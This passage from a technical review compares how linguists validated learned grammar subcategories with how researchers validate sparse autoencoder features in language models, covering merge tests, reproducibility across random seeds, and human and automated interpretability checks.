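bits. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, which needs only one active entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest message, although it is less exact than the other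 two, and none of the figures include the cost of sending the dictionary.

Their example of an undesirable split has two yes-or-no properties, A and B, and a third feature for inputs that have both. On those inputs, the third feature is active instead of the other two, so a sparsity penalty always favours adding it. Description length favours it only if A and B occur together often enough. If each is present on 10 percent of inputs and they are independent, two features take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95. The third feature starts to shorten the description when A and B occur together on somewhere between 2 and 3 percent of inputs, compared with 1 percent by chance.

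This rule does not prevent absorption. With the firing rates from the simulation by Chanin and colleagues (25 percent for the general feature and 5 percent for the specific one), coding the two features separately takes 1.10 bits per input, while coding them with absorption takes 1.01. If the code records the specific feature only when the general one is present, the unabsorbed version takes 0.99 bits, slightly less than the absorbed one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest tree-shaped dictionaries for this reason. Without a built-in hierarchy, minimizing description length favors absorption, just as the sparsity penalty does.

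They tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths with the same error. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser SAEs had features that resembled whole digits, and narrower ones had small fragments. Strokes are a sensible result, but images of digits are much simpler than the activations of a language model.

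### Matching dictionaries by optimal transport

Stitching requires a cutoff for deciding whether two features match. Suvorikova and colleagues instead measure degrees of correspondence. They weight each feature in an SAE by its share of the total energy, then find the way of redistributing one SAE's weights to match another's that minimizes the total penalty. The penalty per unit of weight moved between two features is 2(1 − a), where a is again the similarity of their activations. A small additional term spreads the weight among similar partners. The resulting transport plan shows what fraction of each feature corresponds to each feature in the other SAE.

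Two SAEs trained on a very small language model, for instance, each had a feature whose top words were *mom*, *dad* and *my*. The plan assigned 98.75 percent of one feature's weight to the other, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the other's weight. The first feature is thus almost entirely contained in the second, which also covers other cases. Simply matching the two features would hide this difference.

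The method can also represent splitting and absorption. If a broad feature splits cleanly into narrow ones, the plan divides the broad feature's weight among them in proportion to their energy. In the absorption example with rates of 25 and 5 percent, 80 percent of the general feature's weight goes to its counterpart and 20 percent to the feature that absorbed it. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this only for the features involved, not for a full dictionary, where other features could also receive some of the weight.

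We cannot tell from a transport plan which features could be merged. Two features with the same direction that never fire together are as far apart as this transport cost allows, although merging them would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The same problem remains if we measure similarity by the features' effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if these effects are approximately linear, two features' effects are at most as similar as their activations. Features that never fire together therefore count as causally unrelated, even if each has the same effect when it fires.

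In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compare features without requiring them to fire on the same tokens. They represent each feature by the model's internal states at the tokens where it fires most strongly, then measure how much one feature's collection of states would have to change to match another's. Two features that fire on different but similar tokens are therefore close together. They use these distances to combine features into larger units when they trace how a model reaches an answer. The distances would be a reasonable way to find features to merge, but features that fire in similar contexts do not necessarily have similar effects.

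Suvorikova and colleagues also found that energy is a poor guide to where dictionaries differ. They compared SAEs trained from different starting points on three models, at two widths. The features that held 50 percent of the energy accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the transport cost, while those that held 10 percent accounted for 28 to 40 percent. A merge test limited to high-energy features would miss much of the difference between dictionaries.

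### Which loss to measure

None of these SAE studies merges two features and measures the effect on the language model, which would be the closest equivalent to Petrov and colleagues' test. Such a test could measure the loss in reconstruction, in the language model's predictions, or in a particular behaviour.

Reconstruction error takes the least computation to measure, since the formula above needs only two similarities and an energy. But it has the same faults as the training objective. A test based on it would keep features that merely record scatter, like those in the random dictionary of Makelov and colleagues, because merging them makes the reconstruction less exact. It also doesn't measure how the model uses a direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied features that fire on a large share of tokens. Some seem to exist because they help reconstruct a large part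 of the activations that has little direct influence on the next word. Ablating some of these features changed the model's uncertainty about the next word far more than ablating random features did, while ablating others had a negligible effect.

The language model's loss is the better parallel to the grammar test, because it is the negative log-probability of the text. Merging two features that affect the model's output in the same way will leave this loss unchanged, even if a reader can easily tell them apart. The loss can understate the effect of a merge because the network is redundant, as in the names task, or because the loss is averaged over tokens. If a merge halves the probability of the right word on one token in 100,000 and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by 0.000007. Researchers should therefore report the loss on the tokens where either feature fires, as well as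 the overall average.

A causal test on a chosen behaviour can detect such rare effects, for example by checking whether the model still gives the right first letter after the merge. However, it misses differences that affect only untested behaviours, and the result may depend on the token. A good score also does not guarantee that the features are real. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

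For general use, the language model's loss is the best main criterion. Reconstruction can help find candidate pairs and families, and causal tests can check the merges that affect a behaviour of interest. The merged feature should activate on every token where any of the old features did, and the original reconstruction error should be added back so that only the merge affects the result. Training should then continue, so that the SAE can relearn a useful distinction. Petrov could treat the merge criterion as secondary because his grammars could relearn lost distinctions after every round. The criterion matters more for someone who merges features once in a finished SAE, because no later training can correct a bad merge.

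## Retraining from different random starting points

A merge test examines the units of a single trained model. But EM stops at one of many peaks of the likelihood, and SAE training also has many possible end points, so a second run might produce different units. Training again with a different seed (the number that fixes the random starting point) shows which units reappear. Parsing researchers did this twice, four years apart, and drew opposite conclusions.

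### Four similar grammars, then sixteen different ones

In 2006, Petrov and colleagues described the subcategories of a single grammar, picked at random, because they considered the four grammars they had trained "very similar". After four rounds of splitting, the F1 scores had a variance of only 0.024. The number of subcategories per category had a variance of 0.32, so the counts agreed to within about one.

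This evidence was weaker than it looked. Petrov and colleagues compared their variance of 0.024 with a "deviation" of 0.43 for the grammars of Matsuzaki and colleagues. If that was a standard deviation, it should be compared with 0.15, the square root of their variance, and the difference is a factor of three instead of eighteen. Some agreement on counts was also to be expected, because a category with close to the minimum or maximum number of subcategories has little room to differ between runs. Four rounds of splitting allow at most 16 subcategories, and both proper nouns and plural nouns reached that limit, while simple categories such as the comma hardly split at all.

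In *Products of Random Latent Variable Grammars*, Petrov (2010) trained sixteen grammars with seeds 1 to 16 and changed nothing else. The seed affects only the 1 percent random noise added at each split. After six rounds, the number of subcategories varied widely between grammars, especially for phrasal categories. Petrov also plotted how four of the grammars distributed noun phrases, prepositional phrases, prepositions and determiners among each category's eight most frequent subcategories, and the distributions looked very different from one grammar to another.

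Neither plot compares the contents of individual subcategories. Petrov remarks that it is easy to cherry-pick similarities between grammars but less obvious how to quantify the differences. For a more quantitative comparison, he scored all sixteen grammars on two sections of the treebank. The scores were between 90.6 and 91.4 on one section and between 89.5 and 90.2 on the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.34, and no grammar was the best on both sections.

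Petrov infers that no single grammar should be preferred, which seems right. But the correlation is weak evidence about whether the grammars differ internally. If all sixteen were equally good, chance differences between the test sentences would also produce a low correlation, and with sixteen points the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The scores by phrase type are more informative. Of the four grammars Petrov examined in detail, the one with the highest overall F1 was the worst at quantifier phrases.

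The two papers disagree about the subcategories but not about accuracy, which stayed within a point across all sixteen runs. The earlier paper looked at four grammars after four rounds, and the later one looked at sixteen after six, when a category could have up to 64 subcategories, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the extra rounds and how much from looking more closely.

### Multiplying the grammars together

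Petrov used the disagreement to build a better parser. Each grammar gives every candidate tree a probability, and the combined parser looks for the tree with the highest product:

P(T | sentence) ∝ P(T | sentence, G₁) × P(T | sentence, G₂) × …

The trees carry only the treebank's labels, so one grammar's subcategories don't have to be matched to another's. In practice, the parser multiplies the grammars' expectations for individual rules instead of whole trees, so it can build a tree that does not score highest under any single grammar.

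In one example, two grammars ranked analyses of the phrase *far more expensive than direct Treasury borrowing* differently. The first gave the correct, flat analysis a log score of −11.7 and a deeper one −12.9. The second scored the deeper analysis higher, at −11.5 against −12.4 for the flat one. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the flat analysis wins by −24.1 to −24.4. Adding the probabilities would have chosen the wrong analysis, because a sum depends most on the grammar that gives the highest probability. In a product, any grammar can rule out a tree by giving it a very low probability.

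A product of eight grammars reached an F1 of 91.8 on English, compared with 90.2 for a single grammar. The gain on German was larger, from 80.3 to 84.5. Accuracy on the English development set levelled off after eight grammars. A theorem guarantees that, by a standard measure of divergence, a product is at least as close to the true distribution as its members are on average. It doesn't guarantee that the product will beat its best member, but a product of four grammars did so on every measure that Petrov reports.

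This gain is better evidence that the grammars really differ than the correlation is. The theory section described three grammars with different subcategories that gave every noun phrase the same probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities from such grammars would produce no gain, because squaring or cubing a set of probabilities leaves their order unchanged. The eight grammars must therefore differ in their predictions, not only in their subcategories.

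The grammars might still be noisy copies of one good grammar, since combining noisy estimates of the same thing usually helps too. Petrov tested a version of this idea by repeating the experiment without smoothing, which lowered the accuracy of single grammars by an average of 1.2 points. If the product helped mainly by correcting unreliable estimates, it should have recovered much of that loss, but the gap stayed the same. He concludes that the different peaks of the likelihood correspond to "different data representations rather than to suboptimal parameter estimates".

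That reading is persuasive for each grammar as a whole, though the smoothing test doesn't rule out every kind of noise. The reading doesn't settle whether any particular subcategory is real. A grammar may have found a useful distinction that the others missed, or it may have split a category in a way that is arbitrary but still useful.

### How many SAE features come back

SAE researchers can compare features directly, because each one has a direction in the same activation space. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

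Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the features met both conditions. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

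They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 percent would have had no match. So some features recur reliably while others hardly ever do, and the average describes neither group well.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short strings inside longer words. A feature with a good description may therefore not reappear when an SAE is retrained, and any single SAE probably lacks some features that readers would find sensible.

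Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) objected in *Position* to the pessimism that followed from such results, arguing that researchers should routinely measure consistency and choose SAE designs that achieve it. Their score also pairs features one to one, but it averages the decoder similarities instead of counting those above a threshold. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M, and 83 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model compared the descriptions of paired features and rated those pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning, against 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

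Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as wide, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as width grows. Song and colleagues also chose, for each design, the training settings that gave the highest agreement. This is a fair way to show what is attainable, but it is weaker evidence about an SAE trained for another purpose. Consistency also depended on feature frequency, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

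### Where the unstable features lie

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average probability was about 0.75. Just over half of the features, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs. About 10 percent, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs.

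The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

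The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a part of activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features occupied. They were not scattered at random, which suggests that the unstable features are not noise. The part found in one run also largely fitted the unstable features of the other runs, so the runs seem to have divided the same region in different ways.

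Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did represent the region they occupied. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in curved features. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that such ambiguity need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

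The unstable share fell with more training at first, then settled at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. One would expect this plateau if some features are not identifiable, because more data would not help distinguish between descriptions that fit equally well.

Petrov's product of grammars gained accuracy from the differences between runs, while the features peculiar to one SAE run contributed little. The experiments are not equivalent, because Petrov measured what several grammars gain together, whereas removing a feature from one SAE measures what that SAE loses. A closer parallel would be to combine the outputs of several SAEs and test whether the features found in only one of them improve the result.

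### Designs that agree more often

How often features reappear depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of the same width on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
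| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The original design with a sparsity penalty is the most reproducible and the least accurate. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity at once, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, fall in between. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs with the sparsity penalty than with TopK. But Song and colleagues ranked TopK among the most consistent designs and the penalty-trained SAE lower, which they attribute partly to the penalty-trained SAE having many features that rarely fire. How a study treats such features can affect its comparison. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*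 (2026), for example, counts a feature as "alive" only if its encoder and decoder directions have a similarity above 0.1.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that much of the instability comes from an unnecessary freedom in ordinary SAE training, where a feature's encoder and decoder directions can drift apart until they are almost perpendicular. Aligned training fixes their inner product at 1 for every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with this constraint agreed more closely across seeds throughout training, and their reconstructions were generally better.

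Not every gain in stability is genuine, though. Archetypal SAEs, a 2025 design that ties the dictionary's directions to examples in the data, had seemed unusually consistent. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to starting every run from the same cluster centres. In a vision model, ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting points scored 0.433 on a measure of disagreement between runs, and archetypal SAEs scored 0.243. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared centres scored 0.068, so the archetypal constraint had made the runs less alike.

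A seed test therefore works only if the runs start in different places. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which may account for some of the agreement others had found between them. Grammars have a milder form of this problem. All sixteen of Petrov's grammars started with the treebank's categories, so an NP subcategory in one could never correspond to a VP subcategory in another, and comparing the grammars tests agreement only below the top level of the hierarchy.

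Researchers can also keep the unstable runs and select features from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the usual width from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A reproducible dictionary therefore need not be much less accurate, at least when there is enough compute to train several SAEs first. Unlike Petrov's method, this one discards features peculiar to individual runs, so a rare but real feature that most SAEs miss will probably be lost.

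### Stable totals with different contents

Most SAE papers do not match features across runs. They report an average over several seeds with a margin of error, and a small margin looks like evidence that every run learned the same features. The 2006 grammar paper contains a similar inference, based on F1 scores and split counts.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well while differing in most of their features. They varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations about as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 29 percent of its features passed a test like Paulo and Belrose's. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction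 was only modestly worse, but the share fell to 2 percent. Two of the three example feature pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs shared a starting point. Agreement might have been even lower with different seeds.

A recent claim about hierarchies has the same weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image representations and linked broad features to narrower ones by how often they fired together. Across three seeds, the graph for an ordinary TopK SAE had 2,120 ± 42 features, 3,011 ± 77 links and 225 ± 16 groups of a parent and its children. They infer that "the learned structures are not sensitive to the SAE training process".

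The numbers do not support that conclusion. The graph contained about a third of the SAE's features, so the SAE had roughly 6,100. Suppose every run learned the same 6,100 features and included each one in the graph at random, with probability 0.35. The number of features in the graph would then vary by about 37 from run to run, close to the 42 that Grandien and colleagues report. But only about a third of the features in one run's graph would also be in the next run's. The total of many random choices varies little, just as 10,000 coin tosses give about 5,000 heads each time.

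We can't tell from the small spread in the totals whether the graphs were reproducible or random. Another design in the same comparison is a simpler example. Its totals had a spread of exactly zero because its designers had fixed the hierarchy at 361 parents with 16 children each before training.

Links are harder to reproduce than features, since a link can recur only if the features at both ends do. If 42 percent of features recur, as on Pythia, and they do so independently, at most 18 percent of links can recur. The figure for image features could be much higher, especially if related features tend to recur together. One could measure it by matching the features of two runs, counting the links that connect the same pairs in both, and comparing that count with the count for graphs with shuffled links.

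The same caution applies to the scores of Jin and colleagues, who repeated their comparison of SAE designs with five seeds. The narrow margins make it credible that their method lowers absorption on average, but they don't show that the same words go missing from the same features each time. Suvorikova and colleagues make the related point that their transport cost, a single total for two dictionaries, does not show where the dictionaries disagree.

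### What recurrence says about a feature

A feature that reappears in most runs with independent starting points is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this stability depends on what the language model has learned by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features collapsed. Automatic descriptions of those SAEs' features could still score well, so comparing seeds revealed a failure that checking readability would have missed.

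But runs with different seeds still share a training objective, so a fault in the objective can recur in all of them. Absorption is the clearest case. If the penalty favours a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on *short*, it does so from every starting point, and a feature with that gap may well pass the test. The themeless fragments that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were also similar across runs. Both runs were also trained on the same text, so a quirk of the data could recur too.

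Failure to recur is even weaker evidence. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on artificial data with 80 known features. The best 80 entries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the spare entries could differ between runs. With too few entries, runs may also disagree because each has room for only some of the features. In Ghosh and colleagues' theoretical analysis, more data leads two runs to the same features only if training reaches the best solutions and those solutions all contain the same features. The overlapping solutions in grammars and the plane in the artificial data both violate the second condition.

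*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. For a claim about a particular feature, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations, researchers can also check what the second run learned in its place. If several features of the other SAE together fire on the same tokens and make the same contribution to the reconstruction, the two runs have divided one region differently, and the claim should be about the region. If nothing in the other SAE does this, either the second run missed something or the first run's feature is an accident. Changing the feature's activation and observing the language model's output would help decide between these explanations in a way that a third seed alone could not.

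## Human inspection and comparison with human-made labels

Somebody has to look at a category to find out whether it means anything, whereas a program can match features across seeds or compute a merge loss without anyone knowing what the categories contain. Most claims that a subcategory or feature is meaningful rest on such inspection, so it matters what the person saw and whether a meaningless category would have looked just as convincing.

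### Three words per subcategory

In 2006, Petrov and colleagues read through the one grammar they had picked at random, after four rounds of splitting. For each subcategory of several part-of-speech tags, they printed the three most frequent words. A selection shows the range:

| Subcategory | Most frequent words | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| PRP-1 | it, he, they | subject pronouns |
| PRP-2 | it, them, him | object pronouns |
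| PRP-0 | It, He, I | subject pronouns that begin a sentence |
| NNP-14 | Oct., Nov., Sept. | months |
| NNP-12 | John, Robert, James | first names |
| NNP-9 | Friday, September, August | days and months |
| NNP-3 | York, Francisco, Street | unclear from the list |
| NNP-8 | Congress, Japan, IBM | unclear from the list |
| IN-13 | as, de, Up | unclear from the list |

Petrov and colleagues interpreted the pronoun, month and first-name subcategories themselves. They judged most of the word-level subcategories "recognizable as either classic subcategories or an interpretable division of some other kind". The pronouns are a strong case, because any English grammar book describes the same division. An interpretable division "of some other kind" is a much easier standard to meet, since a determined reader can find some division behind almost any three words.

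A list of words also leaves out where the words occur, which partly defines a subcategory. *York*, *Francisco* and *Street* seem unrelated until one sees that the top words of another subcategory, NNP-15, are *New*, *San* and *Wall*. The grammar has apparently separated the first and second halves of names. The superlatives *least*, *best* and *worst* share a subcategory that often follows one whose top word is *at*, as in *at least*. Two determiner subcategories, DT-0 and DT-8, have the same top words in the same order (*the*, *The*, *a*), so the lists don't show why there are two.

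The top three words may also account for only a small share of a subcategory's occurrences. Petrov and colleagues give probabilities for the determiners at each stage of splitting. The top three words account for 98 percent of occurrences in the final subcategory for *the*, 63 percent in the one for *these*, *both* and *Some*, and only 40 percent in the broad class that the first split produced (*that*, *this*, *some*). Naming that broad class after its top three words ignores most of its occurrences.

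### From words to phrases

Phrase-level subcategories are harder to interpret because their rules refer to other subcategories. The most frequent expansions of ADVP-0, an adverb-phrase subcategory, are RB-13 NP-2, RB-13 PP-3 and IN-15 NP-2. The top words of RB-13 are *up*, *down* and *off*, so ADVP-0 might cover phrases like *up 12 points*. Checking this requires knowing what NP-2 covers, which depends on its own rules.

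Petrov and colleagues wrote that for phrases they could "merely give illustrations". One is S-12, the main clause from the merge test, which they could interpret only by following its rules down two levels to capitalized pronouns and determiners. They called untangling such chains "not trivial". They also described two kinds of verb phrase with an intransitive verb in the past tense. VP-14 occurs in main clauses and usually contains verbs like *said* and *reported*, while VP-15 occurs in subordinate clauses and contains verbs like *did* and *began*. This split, too, could be interpreted only from the words two levels down.

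In *Toward Tree Substitution Grammars with Latent Annotations*, Ferraro, Van Durme and Post (2012) also found that automatic subcategories agree well with human intuition at the level of words. But higher in the tree, the interactions between subcategories are "subtle and difficult to trace", and finding the patterns takes extensive manual analysis. To address this, they let the grammar store larger pieces of tree, so that one unit could show a verb phrase together with the word *will* inside it. This makes a phrase easier to read without changing what its subcategories do, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in how researchers display a grammar.

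Similarly, the text on which an SAE feature fires is probably a good guide to what the feature does if it detects a word, but a poorer one if it mainly influences other features in later layers, since that influence doesn't appear in the text.

### Were the subcategories only partly meaningful?

The learned subcategories are often described as only partly meaningful, which is roughly fair but isn't a measured result. Petrov and colleagues were more positive, calling the whole grammar "human-interpretable", and Ferraro and colleagues said that phrases were hard to analyze, not that they lacked meaning. Neither paper counts how many subcategories its readers could name. In both, the people who built the grammars also interpreted them, knowing which linguistic distinctions they hoped to find. Nobody appears to have published a study in which outsiders judge these subcategories alongside artificial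 ones without knowing which are which.

Some individual cases have better evidence. Ferraro and colleagues trained their own grammar on two sections of the same treebank, after replacing its tags with a coarser set. Two of their pronoun subcategories had the same top words, in the same order, as Petrov and colleagues' PRP-1 and PRP-2. This match between two separately trained grammars supports the labels "subject pronoun" and "object pronoun" more strongly than either team's ability to name the subcategories.

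### Asking people to find the intruder

A controlled test existed at the time, but for topic models. Like latent-annotation grammars, topic models learn hidden categories by fitting text. Each category, called a topic, gives a probability to every word in the document collection, and researchers used to argue for these models by printing the most probable words of a few topics.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) replaced this with a task called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that did not belong. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, nearly everyone picks *apple*. If the topic is incoherent, people have to guess, and they are right about one time in six. The score, called model precision,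 is the share of people who find the intruder.

They tested three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. One newspaper topic included the words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers chose *taxis* as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words. A researcher reading the same list in a paper would probably have labeled the topic "politics" and overlooked the word *taxis*.

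The correlated topic model, which lets topics tend to occur together, generally predicted held-out documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for a standard topic model. But its topics scored worst when people judged them. Chang and colleagues point out that the test may be partly responsible, because an intruder taken from a closely related topic is harder to spot. They also found that models with higher likelihood tended to be less readable, perhaps because topics become less useful to people as they become finer.

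So one shouldn't infer from a grammar's likelihood, even on new sentences, that its subcategories are readable. The useful but hard-to-name subcategory in the theory section supports the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues told their word-intrusion workers to ignore grammatical usage. Using word intrusion on a grammar would require showing words within sentences, because without context nobody could say whether *it* belongs with *he* or with *him*.

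### Comparing categories with labels that already exist

Researchers can also compare the learned categories with distinctions people have already made. Petrov and colleagues reported that their program generally recovered the splits Klein and Manning had made by hand. For instance, it divided adverbs into classes typical of adverb phrases (*also*), noun phrases (*only*) and verb phrases (*not*), as the manual grammar had. One subcategory of plural nouns consists mainly of dates and corresponds to the manual label for expressions of time.

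These matches are plausible, but Petrov and colleagues give neither a criterion for a match nor a list of the manual splits the program missed. The comparison also becomes easier to pass as the grammar grows, because a reader looking for "time nouns" among sixteen subcategories has sixteen chances to find them.

Research on part-of-speech induction, in which a program sorts words into clusters without any labels, has measured this effect. The most common score is many-to-one accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly when each cluster is given the human tag most common among its words. Several clusters may receive the same tag. Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, varied the number of clusters on the Wall Street Journal text, which has 45 tags. Many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85 percent with 200 clusters. If every word in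 the corpus has its own cluster, the score is 100 percent, although that clustering contains no information about grammar.

A common correction is to assign the tags on one half of the corpus and score them on the other. This gives the one-word clusters a score of zero, but Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found that the corrected and uncorrected scores were almost identical for up to 200 clusters. One-to-one accuracy allows only one cluster per tag, so it has the opposite bias. It was highest with 25 to 30 clusters, well below the true number of 45.

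They recommend the V-measure, which stays steadier as the number of clusters changes. It is the harmonic mean of homogeneity *h* and completeness *c*:

h = 1 − H(T|C)/H(T)

c = 1 − H(C|T)/H(C)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty (entropy) about a word's tag, H(T|C) is the uncertainty that remains given the word's cluster, and the second formula swaps the roles of tag and cluster. Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes tags, and completeness is 1 if no tag is spread over several clusters.

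The V-measure is less suitable for subcategories, which are meant to be finer than the labels. Suppose a corpus has equally many nouns and verbs, and a program divides each into two equal clusters without mixing them. Homogeneity is 1, but completeness is only 0.5, so the V-measure is 0.67, even if all four clusters are linguistically sensible. It would be better to use homogeneity or many-to-one accuracy and compare the result with that of random clusters of the same number and sizes. In Christodoulopoulos and colleagues' tests, 45 random clusters scored 14 percent, no better than a single cluster containing every word. Random clusters score higher when there are many small ones, so a program should get credit only for how far it exceeds the random score.

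The human labels are also open to question. One of the measures tested ignores the tags and scores clusters by whether their words can replace each other in the same frame, such as *the … ball*. On this measure, clusters from a program that used no tags scored higher than tags from a tagger trained on the human ones. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues explain that the treebank's tags describe syntax alone, while substitution also depends on meaning. A learned subcategory that disagrees with the treebank may therefore reflect a real distinction that the annotators did not intend to mark.

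It also matters which categories a paper shows. In one experiment, Ferraro and colleagues gave every word the same tag, X, and had their program split it into sixteen subcategories to see whether it would recover a standard set of tags. Their table omits three of the sixteen because they lacked coherence. Even among the thirteen shown, the top words of one "noun" subcategory are *two*, *market* and *brain*, those of one "preposition" subcategory are *up*, *But* and *billion*, and no subcategory corresponds to adjectives. They call the result promising, which is true for pronouns, determiners and conjunctions. But the three omitted subcategories would have been the most useful for judging how often the method fails.

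### Describing SAE features automatically

SAE features have no word lists, so researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what they have in common. When there are tens of thousands of features, researchers leave this work to language models. One model takes the passages and generates a description, and another uses the description to predict where the feature activates. In detection scoring, the second model predicts whether a passage contains any token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it takes passages with highlighted tokens and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Simulation, an older method that requires more compute, predicts the strength of the activation on each token.

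Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of detection. For each of 200 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the top passages. It then classified 100 new passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. For a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

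A description that scores 0.90 on such a test can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags in ordinary text, because most features fire rarely. Suppose a description catches all 50 activating passages and wrongly includes one of the other 50, for an accuracy of 99 percent. If the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, the same description will flag about twenty wrong passages in ordinary text for every right one. This may help explain why an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found that language models work badly when researchers replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its description. Random passages also seldom reveal absorption, since few of them contain the cases where a feature should fire but doesn't.

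*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that automated interpretability scores vary mainly because of choices in the scoring pipeline. The choice between a human and a model judge seems to be a smaller problem. For *C²R*, Jin and colleagues asked three people to repeat the describing and judging for 30 features. GPT-5-mini agreed with 97.3 percent of their predictions, and the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.74. This agreement is a good reason to use a model in place of a person, but it does not make the task a better test of the feature.

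### The intruder test for features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion so that no description of the feature is needed. A judge sees five short passages with highlighted tokens and has to find the one that does not activate the feature. The other four all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strength, which can be any tenth from the weakest to the strongest.

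Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly a little lower. The human judges were again the researchers, but they could not see which passage was the intruder, so this test was better controlled than any human reading of the grammars.

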